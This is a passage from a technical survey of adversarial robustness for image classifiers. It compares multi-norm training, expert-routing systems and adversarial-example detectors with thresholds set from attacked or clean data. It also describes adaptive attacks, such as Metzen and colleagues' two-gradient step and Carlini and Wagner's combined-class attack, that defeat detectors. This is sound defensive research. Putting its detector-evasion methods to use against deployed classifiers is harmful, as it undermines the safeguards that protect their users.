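All these methods train one set of weights to resist every attack. The alternative is to train a separate network for each type of attack and choose between them for each input. Tramèr and Boneh noticed that this choice is easy for rotations on CIFAR-10, because a rotated image has black areas at its edges. A system could send images with such areas to a network trained on rotations and all others to an L∞-trained network. But the rotation-trained network had zero accuracy under their L∞ attack, so an attacker could defeat the system by rotating an image slightly and then adding noise.

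Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to limit this weakness by using only specialists with some resistance to every norm. They build the system in stages:

1. They train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂.
2. They connect the two with a curve of networks, θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. They train ω with MSD at random points on the curve, updating only 30% of its values, which cuts the time for this stage by about 36%.
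3. They find each sampled network's accuracy under its weakest norm and keep the networks within two points of the best.
4. From these, they choose the best network on clean images and the best under each norm. The four become experts in the three layers that matter most for robustness, and share all other layers.
5. They train the experts together with routers, small components that choose one expert in each of the three layers.

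In each epoch, the later stages take about 2K attack passes per image, as MSD does, and the two starting networks take K each. On CIFAR-100, the starting networks trained for 150 epochs each and the later stages for 50 each. If all the attacks use the same K, the whole procedure takes about 500K attack passes per training image, compared with 300K for 150 epochs of MSD.

With the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, the system reached 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100. ERMC, an earlier method based on similar curves, reached 15.86%, and MSD reached 15.21%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so these numbers can't be compared with the ones above. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75, the three methods reached 39.65%, 37.52% and 35.84%, in the same order.

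An adaptive attack casts doubt on the CIFAR-100 lead. Zhang and Wang wrote an L∞ attack that pushes the router towards the L1 expert while making that expert fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under standard L∞ attacks. If the lower figure applies to the whole system at the same budget, the system's true union accuracy can't exceed it and is therefore below the results for both ERMC and MSD. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 38.18%, slightly above ERMC's union accuracy.

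The same attack is more effective when the specialists are too specialised. When Zhang and Wang accepted networks within ten points of the best, rather than within two, ImageNet-100 accuracy under standard L∞ attacks rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the adaptive attack fell from 38.18% to 15.67%.

### Attacks that are not on the list

Training against three norms still leaves out many perturbations. Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks that the networks had not been trained on, including an L0 attack that changes up to nine pixels and a JPEG attack that changes the image's compressed form.

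| Training | L0 | Fog | Snow | Gabor noise | Elastic warping | JPEG | Union of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 79.0% | 41.4% | 22.9% | 40.5% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
| L∞ only | 55.5% | 44.7% | 32.9% | 53.8% | 56.6% | 33.4% | 19.1% |
| E-AT | 58.5% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 50.7% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 21.9% |
| Max | 56.2% | 42.9% | 35.4% | 49.8% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 55.5% | 40.5% | 40.2% | 52.9% | 60.3% | 56.1% | 26.1% |

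Multi-norm training improved union accuracy by three to seven points over L∞ training, mostly by increasing resistance to JPEG and snow attacks. However, accuracy under fog fell, and the L1-trained network resisted the nine-pixel attack far better than any multi-norm network. Even with RAMP, an attacker who could choose among the six attacks would succeed on about three images in four.

Some methods aim for wider protection without training on more attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses variation regularisation, which penalises a network if two perturbed versions of the same image, both within the training budget, can produce very different outputs. An ordinary L2-trained ResNet-18 had 66.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack used in training, but 0.3% when each image had to be classified correctly under that attack and four others. Variation regularisation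 raised the second figure to 9.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 85.8%.

The perceptual adversarial training in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) limits the attacker's changes by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, instead of by an Lp norm. A slight warp can change many pixels by large amounts and still leave an image looking almost the same, so a small LPIPS budget may include it when a small Lp budget doesn't. The paper concludes that the perturbations within an LPIPS budget closely approximate the set of all perturbations that people can't see, and that training on them protects against unforeseen attacks. The defender still has to choose a distance and a budget, and the breadth of the protection depends on how closely LPIPS matches human vision. A conspicuous change that leaves the correct label intact, such as dense fog, can fall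 outside the budget.

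## Rejection thresholds set from adversarial examples

Even training against three norms leaves a classifier exposed to other attacks. Some defenders therefore leave the classifier unchanged and try to recognise attacked images without having to find their correct labels. Many of these detectors still depend on attacks generated in advance, because the defender uses adversarial examples to decide which detector scores are suspicious.

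### From attacked images to a threshold

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The defender trains the classifier and freezes its weights.
2. An attack turns each image in a calibration set into an adversarial example.
3. The network processes the clean and attacked images, and the defender computes one or more scores for each image from the network's outputs or intermediate features.
4. The defender fits a detector that combines these into a single score, which is higher for images that resemble the attacked ones.
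5. The defender places the threshold between the clean scores and the attacked scores.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, used a small second network as the detector. It branches off a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They attacked all 45,000 of the classifier's training images, then trained the detector for 20 epochs on the clean and attacked versions. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector labelled more than 80% correctly for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. A detector with 90% accuracy on such a test set can still reject one clean image in ten.

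### LID and Mahalanobis scores

Two well-known detectors from 2018 replace the second network with statistics of the classifier's features. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed, measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spread out. With r₁ to rₖ for the distances from the image's features to those of its k nearest clean images, in increasing order, the estimate is:

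LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

If an image's nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, its LID is 8.5, because the distances are nearly equal, as they tend to be in a high-dimensional space. The detector relies on adversarial examples having higher LID values than clean images.

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee and colleagues, measures how far an image's features f lie from the nearest class average:

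M = min over j of (f − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μⱼ)

Here μⱼ is the average feature vector of class j, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 in the first feature adds 1 to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds 100. The score therefore rises most when an attack changes features that normally vary little.

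Both methods compute their statistic at several layers and combine the values with logistic regression:

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + a₁s₁ + … + aₘsₘ)))

The statistics s₁ to sₘ measure how unusual an image is compared with clean data, but the defender fits the weights a₁ to aₘ and the constant b on both clean and attacked images. If the calibration attack mainly disturbs the last layers, those layers will get large weights, and the detector may miss an attack whose effects are clearest in other layers.

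### A threshold from Otsu's rule

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare an image's features with the average features of each class at each layer. For each class, they add up the similarities across layers, and the highest total is the image's score. An adversarial example's features are close to one class in the early layers and to another in the later layers, so its total tends to be low for every class. The system rejects images that score below the threshold.

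They set the threshold with Otsu's rule, which comes from image processing, where it separates dark pixels from light ones. It tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that maximises:

w₁ · w₂ · (m₁ − m₂)²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of scores below and above the threshold, and m₁ and m₂ are the average scores of the two groups. For scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.0225, and a threshold of 0.55 gives 0.013.

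On CIFAR-10, the rule gave a threshold of 0.6855, and the detector caught 80.28% of attacks. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 test images and an attacked copy of each. They describe no separate calibration set, so they probably chose the threshold on the same images they used to measure detection.

The detector also rejected many clean images. The system reclassifies rejected images using features from the middle layers, and its accuracy on clean images was 82.77%, compared with 92.03% for the original network. Accepted images keep their original label, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from rejected images. The detector must therefore have rejected at least 9.3% of clean images.

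The threshold in Sun and colleagues' method depends on the attacked images in the calibration data, although they describe the method as using no prior information about attacks. The class averages come from clean images alone.

### The cost of calibration

The attack dominates the computation here too. With one forward-backward pass per attack step, calibration takes:

passes = images × norms × steps × random starts

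| Calibration | Images | Norms | Steps | Starts | Passes | Epochs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 200,000 | 4 |
| One norm | 10,000 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 400,000 | 8 |
| Metzen and colleagues, iterative attack | 45,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 450,000 | 9 |
| Three norms, thorough search | 10,000 | 3 | 100 | 10 | 30,000,000 | 600 |

The last column divides the passes by 50,000, the number of passes in one ordinary training epoch on CIFAR-10. The thorough version takes 75 times as many passes as the version with one norm and 40 steps. It takes a little over a third of the 82.5 million passes in Jung and Szyller's adversarial training run, and would take about half an hour on their hardware. Some attacks need far more passes. The elastic-net attack uses up to 9,000 steps per image, so attacking 10,000 images can take 90 million passes.

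A defender who only needs to place a threshold can often reasonably save computation by using fewer images. If the true detection rate is 93.3%, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.25 percentage points with 10,000 attacked images and 0.8 points with 1,000. The thorough search over three norms takes 3 million passes with 1,000 images. A detector with many weights of its own, like Metzen and colleagues' network, needs more examples.

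The defender has to repeat the whole calibration whenever the classifier's weights change, because both the attacks and the features depend on them. A new norm, a new budget or a stronger attack algorithm also requires new adversarial examples. If only the detector changes, the defender can recompute the scores on stored examples, unless the attack also targets the detector, in which case the defender has to rerun the attack for each new version. A change in the clean inputs, such as images from a different camera, shifts the clean scores and requires a new threshold.

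### How another norm can defeat the threshold

Suppose the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the scores of attacked calibration images follow N(3, 1). With equal numbers of each, Otsu's rule puts the threshold halfway between the means, at 1.5. The system then rejects 6.7% of clean images and 93.3% of attacked images.

If an attacker uses another norm and the resulting scores follow N(1, 1), the detection rate drops to 30.9%, even though these images still score higher than clean ones on average. The false rejection rate stays at 6.7%, so a defender who monitors only clean inputs won't notice the drop.

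| Threshold | False rejection | Detection, known attack | Detection, other norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 74.9% | 9.2% |

Recalibrating on the other norm moves the threshold to 0.5. That raises detection to 69.1%, but the system then rejects 30.9% of clean images. No threshold can separate scores that overlap this much, so the defender would need a different score.

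Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, give a general bound on the error under an unfamiliar attack:

error on new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + label disagreement

The distance d is twice the largest gap between the two attacks' probabilities for any set of inputs. The last term is zero if the same inputs count as adversarial in both settings. In the example, the gap is largest for scores above 2, which the known attack produces 84.1% of the time and the new one 15.9%. This gap is 68.3 points, so d is 1.37 and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%. The gap itself gives a more useful limit, since the detection rate can't fall by more than 68.3 points at any threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, it falls by 62.5 points.

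A defender can also fit one detector for each norm. If three detectors each have a false rejection rate of 6.7%, their errors are independent, and the system rejects any image that at least one of them flags, the combined false rejection rate is 18.7%. Granese and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, choosing the weights separately for each input to limit the loss against the worst attack. Their method needs no new training data, but it is optimal only if the defender already has an effective detector for every attack.

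### Transfer between attacks and norms

Metzen and colleagues used a ten-class subset of ImageNet to test how well their detectors recognised attacks they were not trained on. The fast attack is FGSM, and the iterative attacks work much like PGD. DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%.

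| Detector fitted on | Fast L∞ | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast L∞ | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The detector and the clean images are the same across each row, so only the detection rate changes, and it changes by twice as many points as the accuracy. When the attacker switched from the iterative L2 attack to its L∞ version, the detector fitted on L2 lost 29 points of accuracy, which means its detection rate fell by about 58 points. The detection rate of the detector fitted on L∞ fell by about 26 points when the attacker switched to L2.

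The loss from L2 to L∞ occurred even though the L2 budget probably included every L∞ perturbation in the test. The budgets were 800 for L2 and 2 for L∞, on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by 2 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the classifier's usual input size, gives an L2 size of 776. If the L2 budget did include them all, a classifier that resisted every perturbation within it would also resist the L∞ attack. But a detector learns what the output of a particular attack looks like, and an L2 attack rarely produces changes nearly as uniform as those of an L∞ attack.

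A change of norm doesn't always cause such a loss. The two DeepFool detectors scored at least 81% on every attack. On CIFAR-10, detectors also transferred well between the L∞ and L2 versions of the same attack. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget of the attacks it was fitted on. Detectors fitted on small perturbations usually recognised larger ones, while detectors fitted on large perturbations did worse on small ones. An exception on ImageNet was a detector fitted on L2 attacks with a budget of 400, which did no better than chance against those same attacks. A detector fitted at 1,200 recognised the 400-budget attacks with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable and the problem lay in training the first detector.

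Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, tested whether a different kind of detector transfers between norms. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons, chosen at random from the half whose activity differed most between clean and attacked images, and fitted a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to these values. They used three L∞ attacks, two L2 attacks and one L0 attack. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. In the example with normal distributions, the AUC is 0.98 for the known attack and 0.76 for the other norm.

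| Dataset | Fitted on | AUC under L∞ | AUC under L2 | AUC under L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MNIST | L2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | L0 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector fitted on L∞ attacks was perfect against them but almost useless against the other attacks. The detector fitted on L2 attacks worked much better across norms. Metzen and colleagues found the reverse for iterative attacks on ImageNet, where the detector fitted on L2 attacks transferred worse.

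The attack budgets probably explain part of the pattern. Eniser and colleagues allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, whereas their L2 attacks search for small perturbations. A detector can recognise such large L∞ noise without learning anything that helps it detect subtle changes. The test therefore changed both the norm and the visibility of the attack, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.54 can't be attributed to the norm alone.

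Fitting the detector on all six attacks nearly removed the gap between norms, with CIFAR-10 AUCs of 1.00 under L∞, 0.89 under L2 and 0.94 under L0. But this detector rejected 34% of clean CIFAR-10 images while catching 99% of attacks. The data contained about seven attacked images for every clean one, which probably biased the detector toward rejecting images. Overall accuracy was still 95% because few of the test images were clean.

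### A claim of near-perfect transfer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, report much better transfer. They added small components to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and trained these components to separate clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. They trained a separate detector on each of eight attacks and tested each one on all eight. Most accuracies were above 98%, and the lowest was 94.47%, for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity. For that pair, the macro-F1 score, which gives the clean and attacked classes equal weight, was only 84.39%.

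These results are weak evidence about transfer between norms, because all eight attacks probably use L∞. Eniser and colleagues class three of them (FGSM, BIM and PGD) as L∞ attacks, and four more (RFGSM, MIFGSM, DIFGSM and TIFGSM) are variants of FGSM, judging by their names. Zhang and colleagues don't state a norm for any of the eight, but their budgets of 5/255 and 10/255 are typical of L∞. Eniser and colleagues had already found near-perfect transfer between L∞ attacks, with a detector AUC of 1.00 for every pair they tried.

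A detector can depend on known attacks even when its threshold comes from clean images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to a medical image and measures how much the classifier's output changes. Noise tends to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, so the output moves back towards the original class. The default threshold is two standard deviations of the changes that noise causes for clean images.

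Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did, however, use attacked images to choose the amount of noise. A standard deviation of 0.03 worked best overall, but 0.01 was best against DeepFool, probably because its perturbations are smaller. At 0.03, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks and rejected 3.0% of clean images. They recommend choosing the threshold by hand for each model and adjusting both the threshold and the noise to the application. They also say that an attacker can't adapt to the method, but they tested only four standard attacks. An adaptive attacker could average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image to find a perturbation that still works when noise is added.

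### Attacks that target the detector

In all these transfer tests, the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who takes it into account can defeat it without changing the norm.

Metzen and colleagues showed this with an L∞ attack that follows two gradients at once:

step = α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(g) + σ · sign(h) ]

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, and h is the gradient of the detector's loss when the correct answer is "adversarial". Following g makes the classifier more likely to be wrong, and following h makes the image look cleaner to the detector. σ controls the balance between the two. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of only 1/255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and the detector's accuracy to nearly 50%, the level of guessing.

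They then trained a detector against this attack, generating new examples for every batch and drawing σ at random. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of σ they tried. That is a clear improvement, but a detector that rejects 10% of clean images and misses half of all attacks would also score 70%. The approach also loses the advantage of calibrating only once. Training for 20 epochs, with ten attack steps on half of the 45,000 images in each epoch, would require 4.5 million passes for the attack, ten times as many as attacking each image once.

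Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including Metzen and colleagues', and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that didn't take the detector into account. When the attacker knew the detector's weights, five of the ten gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. An attacker who knew the design but not the weights could train a similar detector, attack that, and use the resulting images against the real one.

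For one defence that used a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their scores Zⱼ, and the extra class gets:

Z_extra = (D + 1) · max over j of Zⱼ

D is the detector's output, which is positive for images it flags. Suppose the class scores are 4, 7 and 1. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 10.5, the highest score, so the system rejects the image. If D is −0.2, the extra class scores 5.6, so the system accepts the image as the second class. A standard attack that makes one of the ordinary classes score highest therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

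The combined attack always succeeded. Its perturbations were only about 10% larger on MNIST, and less than 5% larger on CIFAR-10, than those needed without a detector. Both the original and the adapted attacks used L2, so a mismatch between norms did not contribute to the result. Carlini and Wagner stress that the form of the attacker's loss is important, because the most obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

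### Why LID failed under its own norm

Results for the LID and Mahalanobis detectors also show the need to separate the effect of a new norm from that of a better attack. Stutz and colleagues tested both detectors with their usual 1% limit on false rejections. The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. The budgets were 0.03 for L∞, 2 for L2, 24 for L1 and ten pixels for L0.

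| Dataset | Detector | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 99.0% | 70.6% | 89.4% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 94.1% | 90.6% | 97.6% | 49.8% |
| SVHN | LID | 91.0% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 41.6% |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 73.0% | 78.1% | 67.5% | 41.5% |

LID did worst on CIFAR-10 under L∞, at 99.0%, even though Stutz and colleagues had used that norm to choose the detectors' settings. They also refitted the logistic regression for each norm, which gave the detectors an advantage. A mismatch between norms therefore can't explain the 99.0%, and the 70.6% under L2 doesn't show how a detector fitted on a different norm would do.

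The attacks didn't follow the gradient of the detector's score either. They raised the classifier's loss or its confidence in a wrong class, using 40 to 1,000 steps and up to 25 random starts. For each test image, Stutz and colleagues then kept the adversarial example with the worst detection score. Choosing the best of many attempts makes an attack much stronger. If a detector catches 90% of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 31 attempts gets at least one past it 96% of the time. Real attempts on the same image are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but a detection rate averaged over single attempts can still greatly overstate how well the detector withstands repeated attempts.

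The strict threshold probably contributed too. In the example with normal distributions, lowering false rejections from 6.7% to 1% cuts detection of the known attack from 93.3% to 74.9%. An AUC doesn't show this loss because it averages over all thresholds, including many that reject too many clean images to be usable.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closely linked, which makes it less likely that a better detector would solve the problem. He defines a system with a detector as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within the budget. Rejecting the clean image therefore counts as a failure.

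His Theorem 4 holds for any distance measure, including each of the Lp norms:

**If a system with a detector has robust error β at budget ε, there is a classifier without rejection that has robust error of at most β at budget ε/2.**

The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of x, as follows:

1. It runs the original system on x̂ and returns the label if the system accepts the input.
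2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an accepted input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ and returns its label.
3. If no such input exists, it returns a random label.

Suppose the original system is robust on x, and the attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 can always succeed, because x is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted input, but that input is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x, which means its label is also correct. The new classifier therefore fails only on images where the original system wasn't robust.

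The budget halves because the search may move away from x by as much as the attacker did. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether reported results were plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at the time. He checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such an advance in classification. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

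A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier with robust error β at ε/2 into a detector with robust error of at most β at ε. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepts an attacked input with the wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of that input must then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between it and the original image. The midpoint is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier wasn't robust on that image at ε/2.

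For example, if the leading CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 holds against every possible attack, then a detector exists with robust accuracy of at least 75.28% at 16/255. The detector's guaranteed accuracy on clean images would also be only 75.28%, although the classifier labels 93.6% of them correctly, because the detector rejects any clean image too close to a class boundary.

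Neither construction is practical for ordinary neural networks. Both require an exact search through all the inputs within a given distance, and no efficient general method is known. A gradient-based search can miss the required input, in which case the guarantee fails. Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers would still be surprising, because the reduction requires no additional training data, and a shortage of data seemed to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation. But the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for a task where every equally robust classifier would take too long to run.

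## Rejection thresholds set from clean data

A defender can also set a rejection threshold without attacking any images. The defender decides what share of clean inputs the system may reject, scores clean images that the classifier hasn't trained on, and sets the threshold so that the system rejects that share of them. With 1,000 images and a limit of 1%, the system rejects the ten most suspicious.

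This takes 1,000 forward passes and no gradients, compared with 200,000 forward-backward passes for Sun and colleagues' calibration. The threshold also stays the same when a new norm, budget or attack appears. However, the threshold is only approximate because it depends on ten images. The standard error of the false rejection rate is 0.3 percentage points, so the actual rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

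Fixing the false rejection rate does not determine how many attacks the system will catch. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a 5% limit on false rejections catches 91% of the known attack and 26% of the attack under the other norm. Stutz and colleagues applied a 1% limit to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with the network's confidence as the score. Robust error was 100% under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, so the defence depends on finding a better score.

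In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplify each image by reducing its colour depth or smoothing neighbouring pixels, then measure how much the network's class probabilities change. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples. It caught at least 98% of those from Carlini and Wagner's L∞, L2 and L0 attacks but only 20.8% of those from the fast gradient sign method, which also uses the L∞ norm, so the norm did not determine the detection rate. None of the attacks took the detector into account. Xu and colleagues also chose the combination of simplifications that worked best against these attacks, so the detector depended on known attacks although its threshold did not.

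### Deep neural rejection

Deep neural rejection, which Sotgiu and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses no adversarial examples at any stage. The defender builds it as follows:

1. The defender trains a network in the ordinary way and freezes its weights.
2. For each of three layers, the defender trains a support vector machine (SVM) on that layer's features. Each SVM gives a score for all ten classes.
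3. The defender trains a fourth SVM, the combiner, on the resulting 30 scores. It gives ten final scores, s₁ to s₁₀.
4. The defender sets the threshold θ so that 10% of clean images have no final score above it.
5. For a new image, the system returns the class with the highest final score, or rejects the image if that score is θ or lower.

Each SVM compares an image's features z with those of stored training images, called support vectors. With zᵢ for the features of a support vector and aᵢ for its weight, the score for one class is:

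s(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b

The exponential term shrinks quickly with distance. If γ is 1, it is 0.37 at a distance of 1, 0.02 at 2 and 0.0001 at 3. An image whose features are far from those of all the training images therefore gets a low score for every class, and the system rejects it.

An earlier method, neural rejection, used a single SVM on the last layer. But even a small perturbation can make an image's last-layer features look just like those of the wrong class. Sotgiu and colleagues added earlier layers because the perturbed image's features may still look unusual there.

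They trained the networks on 30,000 MNIST or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and the SVMs on 10,000 other images. The combiner had to be trained on scores like those the SVMs give new images, so they split the 10,000 into three parts and scored each part with SVMs trained on the other two.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sotgiu and colleagues tested the system with the adaptive attack described earlier. With y for the correct class, it minimises:

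Ω = s_y − max over j ≠ y of sⱼ

The attack stays within an L2 budget. At every iteration it tries a series of step sizes, each twice the previous one, and keeps the best. The longer steps help it escape flat regions.

The results follow the same pattern on both datasets. With no attack, the system is slightly less accurate than the undefended network, because rejected clean images count as errors. As the attack budget grows from zero, the system first rejects more images because their features move away from the training data. At larger budgets, the features reach the region of another class, and the system accepts the images with the wrong label. Its accuracy still falls more slowly than that of the undefended network.

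Deep neural rejection did slightly better than neural rejection. On CIFAR-10 at budgets between 0.1 and 1, and on MNIST at 0.5, deep neural rejection rejected fewer images but was more accurate overall because it made fewer errors on the images it accepted.

The scoring makes small attacks look less harmful than they are, because rejecting an attacked image counts as a success while rejecting a clean one counts as an error. A system that rejects 10% of clean images can't score above 90% without an attack, but would score 100% if a tiny perturbation made it reject everything. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) saw accuracy rise at small perturbation budgets for this reason.

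Crecchi and colleagues also found that attacks on deep neural rejection often got stuck in the rejection region, where the gradients are almost zero. This gradient masking comes from the exponential term. At a distance of 3, the term's slope is about 0.0007 if γ is 1 and 0.24 if γ is 0.1. They therefore computed gradients on a copy of the system with a smaller γ to attack the original. Sotgiu and colleagues' attack did not include this step, so their results may be too favourable.

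Both teams tested only L2 attacks. Nothing in the method's design favours L2, but the results don't show whether its scores would separate L∞ or L1 attacks from clean images.

### The cost of comparing images at test time

Deep neural rejection saves computation before deployment but adds some for every image it classifies. A related detector, deep k-nearest neighbours, compares each new image with every training image at several layers. With 10,000 training images and three layers, it makes 30,000 comparisons per new image.

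SVMs keep only some of the training images, but the saving over nearest neighbours can be small. On CIFAR-10, Crecchi and colleagues counted 15,555 support vectors across three SVMs, one per layer, which is about half as many as nearest neighbours would need. The combiner kept another 10,000, as many as there were training images, although each of its comparisons involves only 30 scores.

Their method, FADER, replaces each SVM with a small network that uses the same kind of exponential term. The defender chooses how many stored points, or prototypes, the network has, and training adjusts the position and width of each one. An SVM's stored points have to be training images and all share a single width, so a few well-placed prototypes can replace many support vectors.

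| Dataset | Method | Prototypes before | Prototypes with FADER | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy with FADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neural rejection | 736 | 10 | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | Deep neural rejection | 14,567 | 560 | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural rejection | 5,257 | 100 | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep neural rejection | 25,555 | 1,000 | 91.3% | 89.2% |

The totals for deep neural rejection are the sums of the counts for each part, and they give a reduction of about 26 times on both datasets. Crecchi and colleagues give 20 times for MNIST and 28 times for CIFAR-10, because some of their totals don't match these sums. Rejections can't have been counted as errors in the accuracies, since the threshold rejects 10% of clean images.

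Accuracy under attack was similar with and without FADER. Crecchi and colleagues also report no loss of accuracy on clean images, except that deep neural rejection lost two points on CIFAR-10.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues use the classifier's own confidence as the score. In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the perturbation budget, but just outside it the network may be equally confident in a wrong class. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, in the hope that confidence will stay low for perturbations beyond the budget and for those bounded in other norms.

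The training attack looks for the perturbation that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of fₖ(x + δ)

Here fₖ is the probability that the network gives class k.

The network then learns to match a target that mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

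Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target fade very quickly. For ten classes, the values are:

| Perturbation size, as a share of the budget | λ | Target probability for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

Half of each batch is clean, and the other half is attacked with 40 steps per image. Training therefore takes an average of 20 + 1 = 21 forward-backward passes per image, nearly twice as many as ten-step PGD training. Setting the thresholds from clean data removes the attacks from the calibration, but training the defence still takes a lot of compute.

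After training, Stutz and colleagues set the threshold by applying their 1% limit to 1,000 held-out images.

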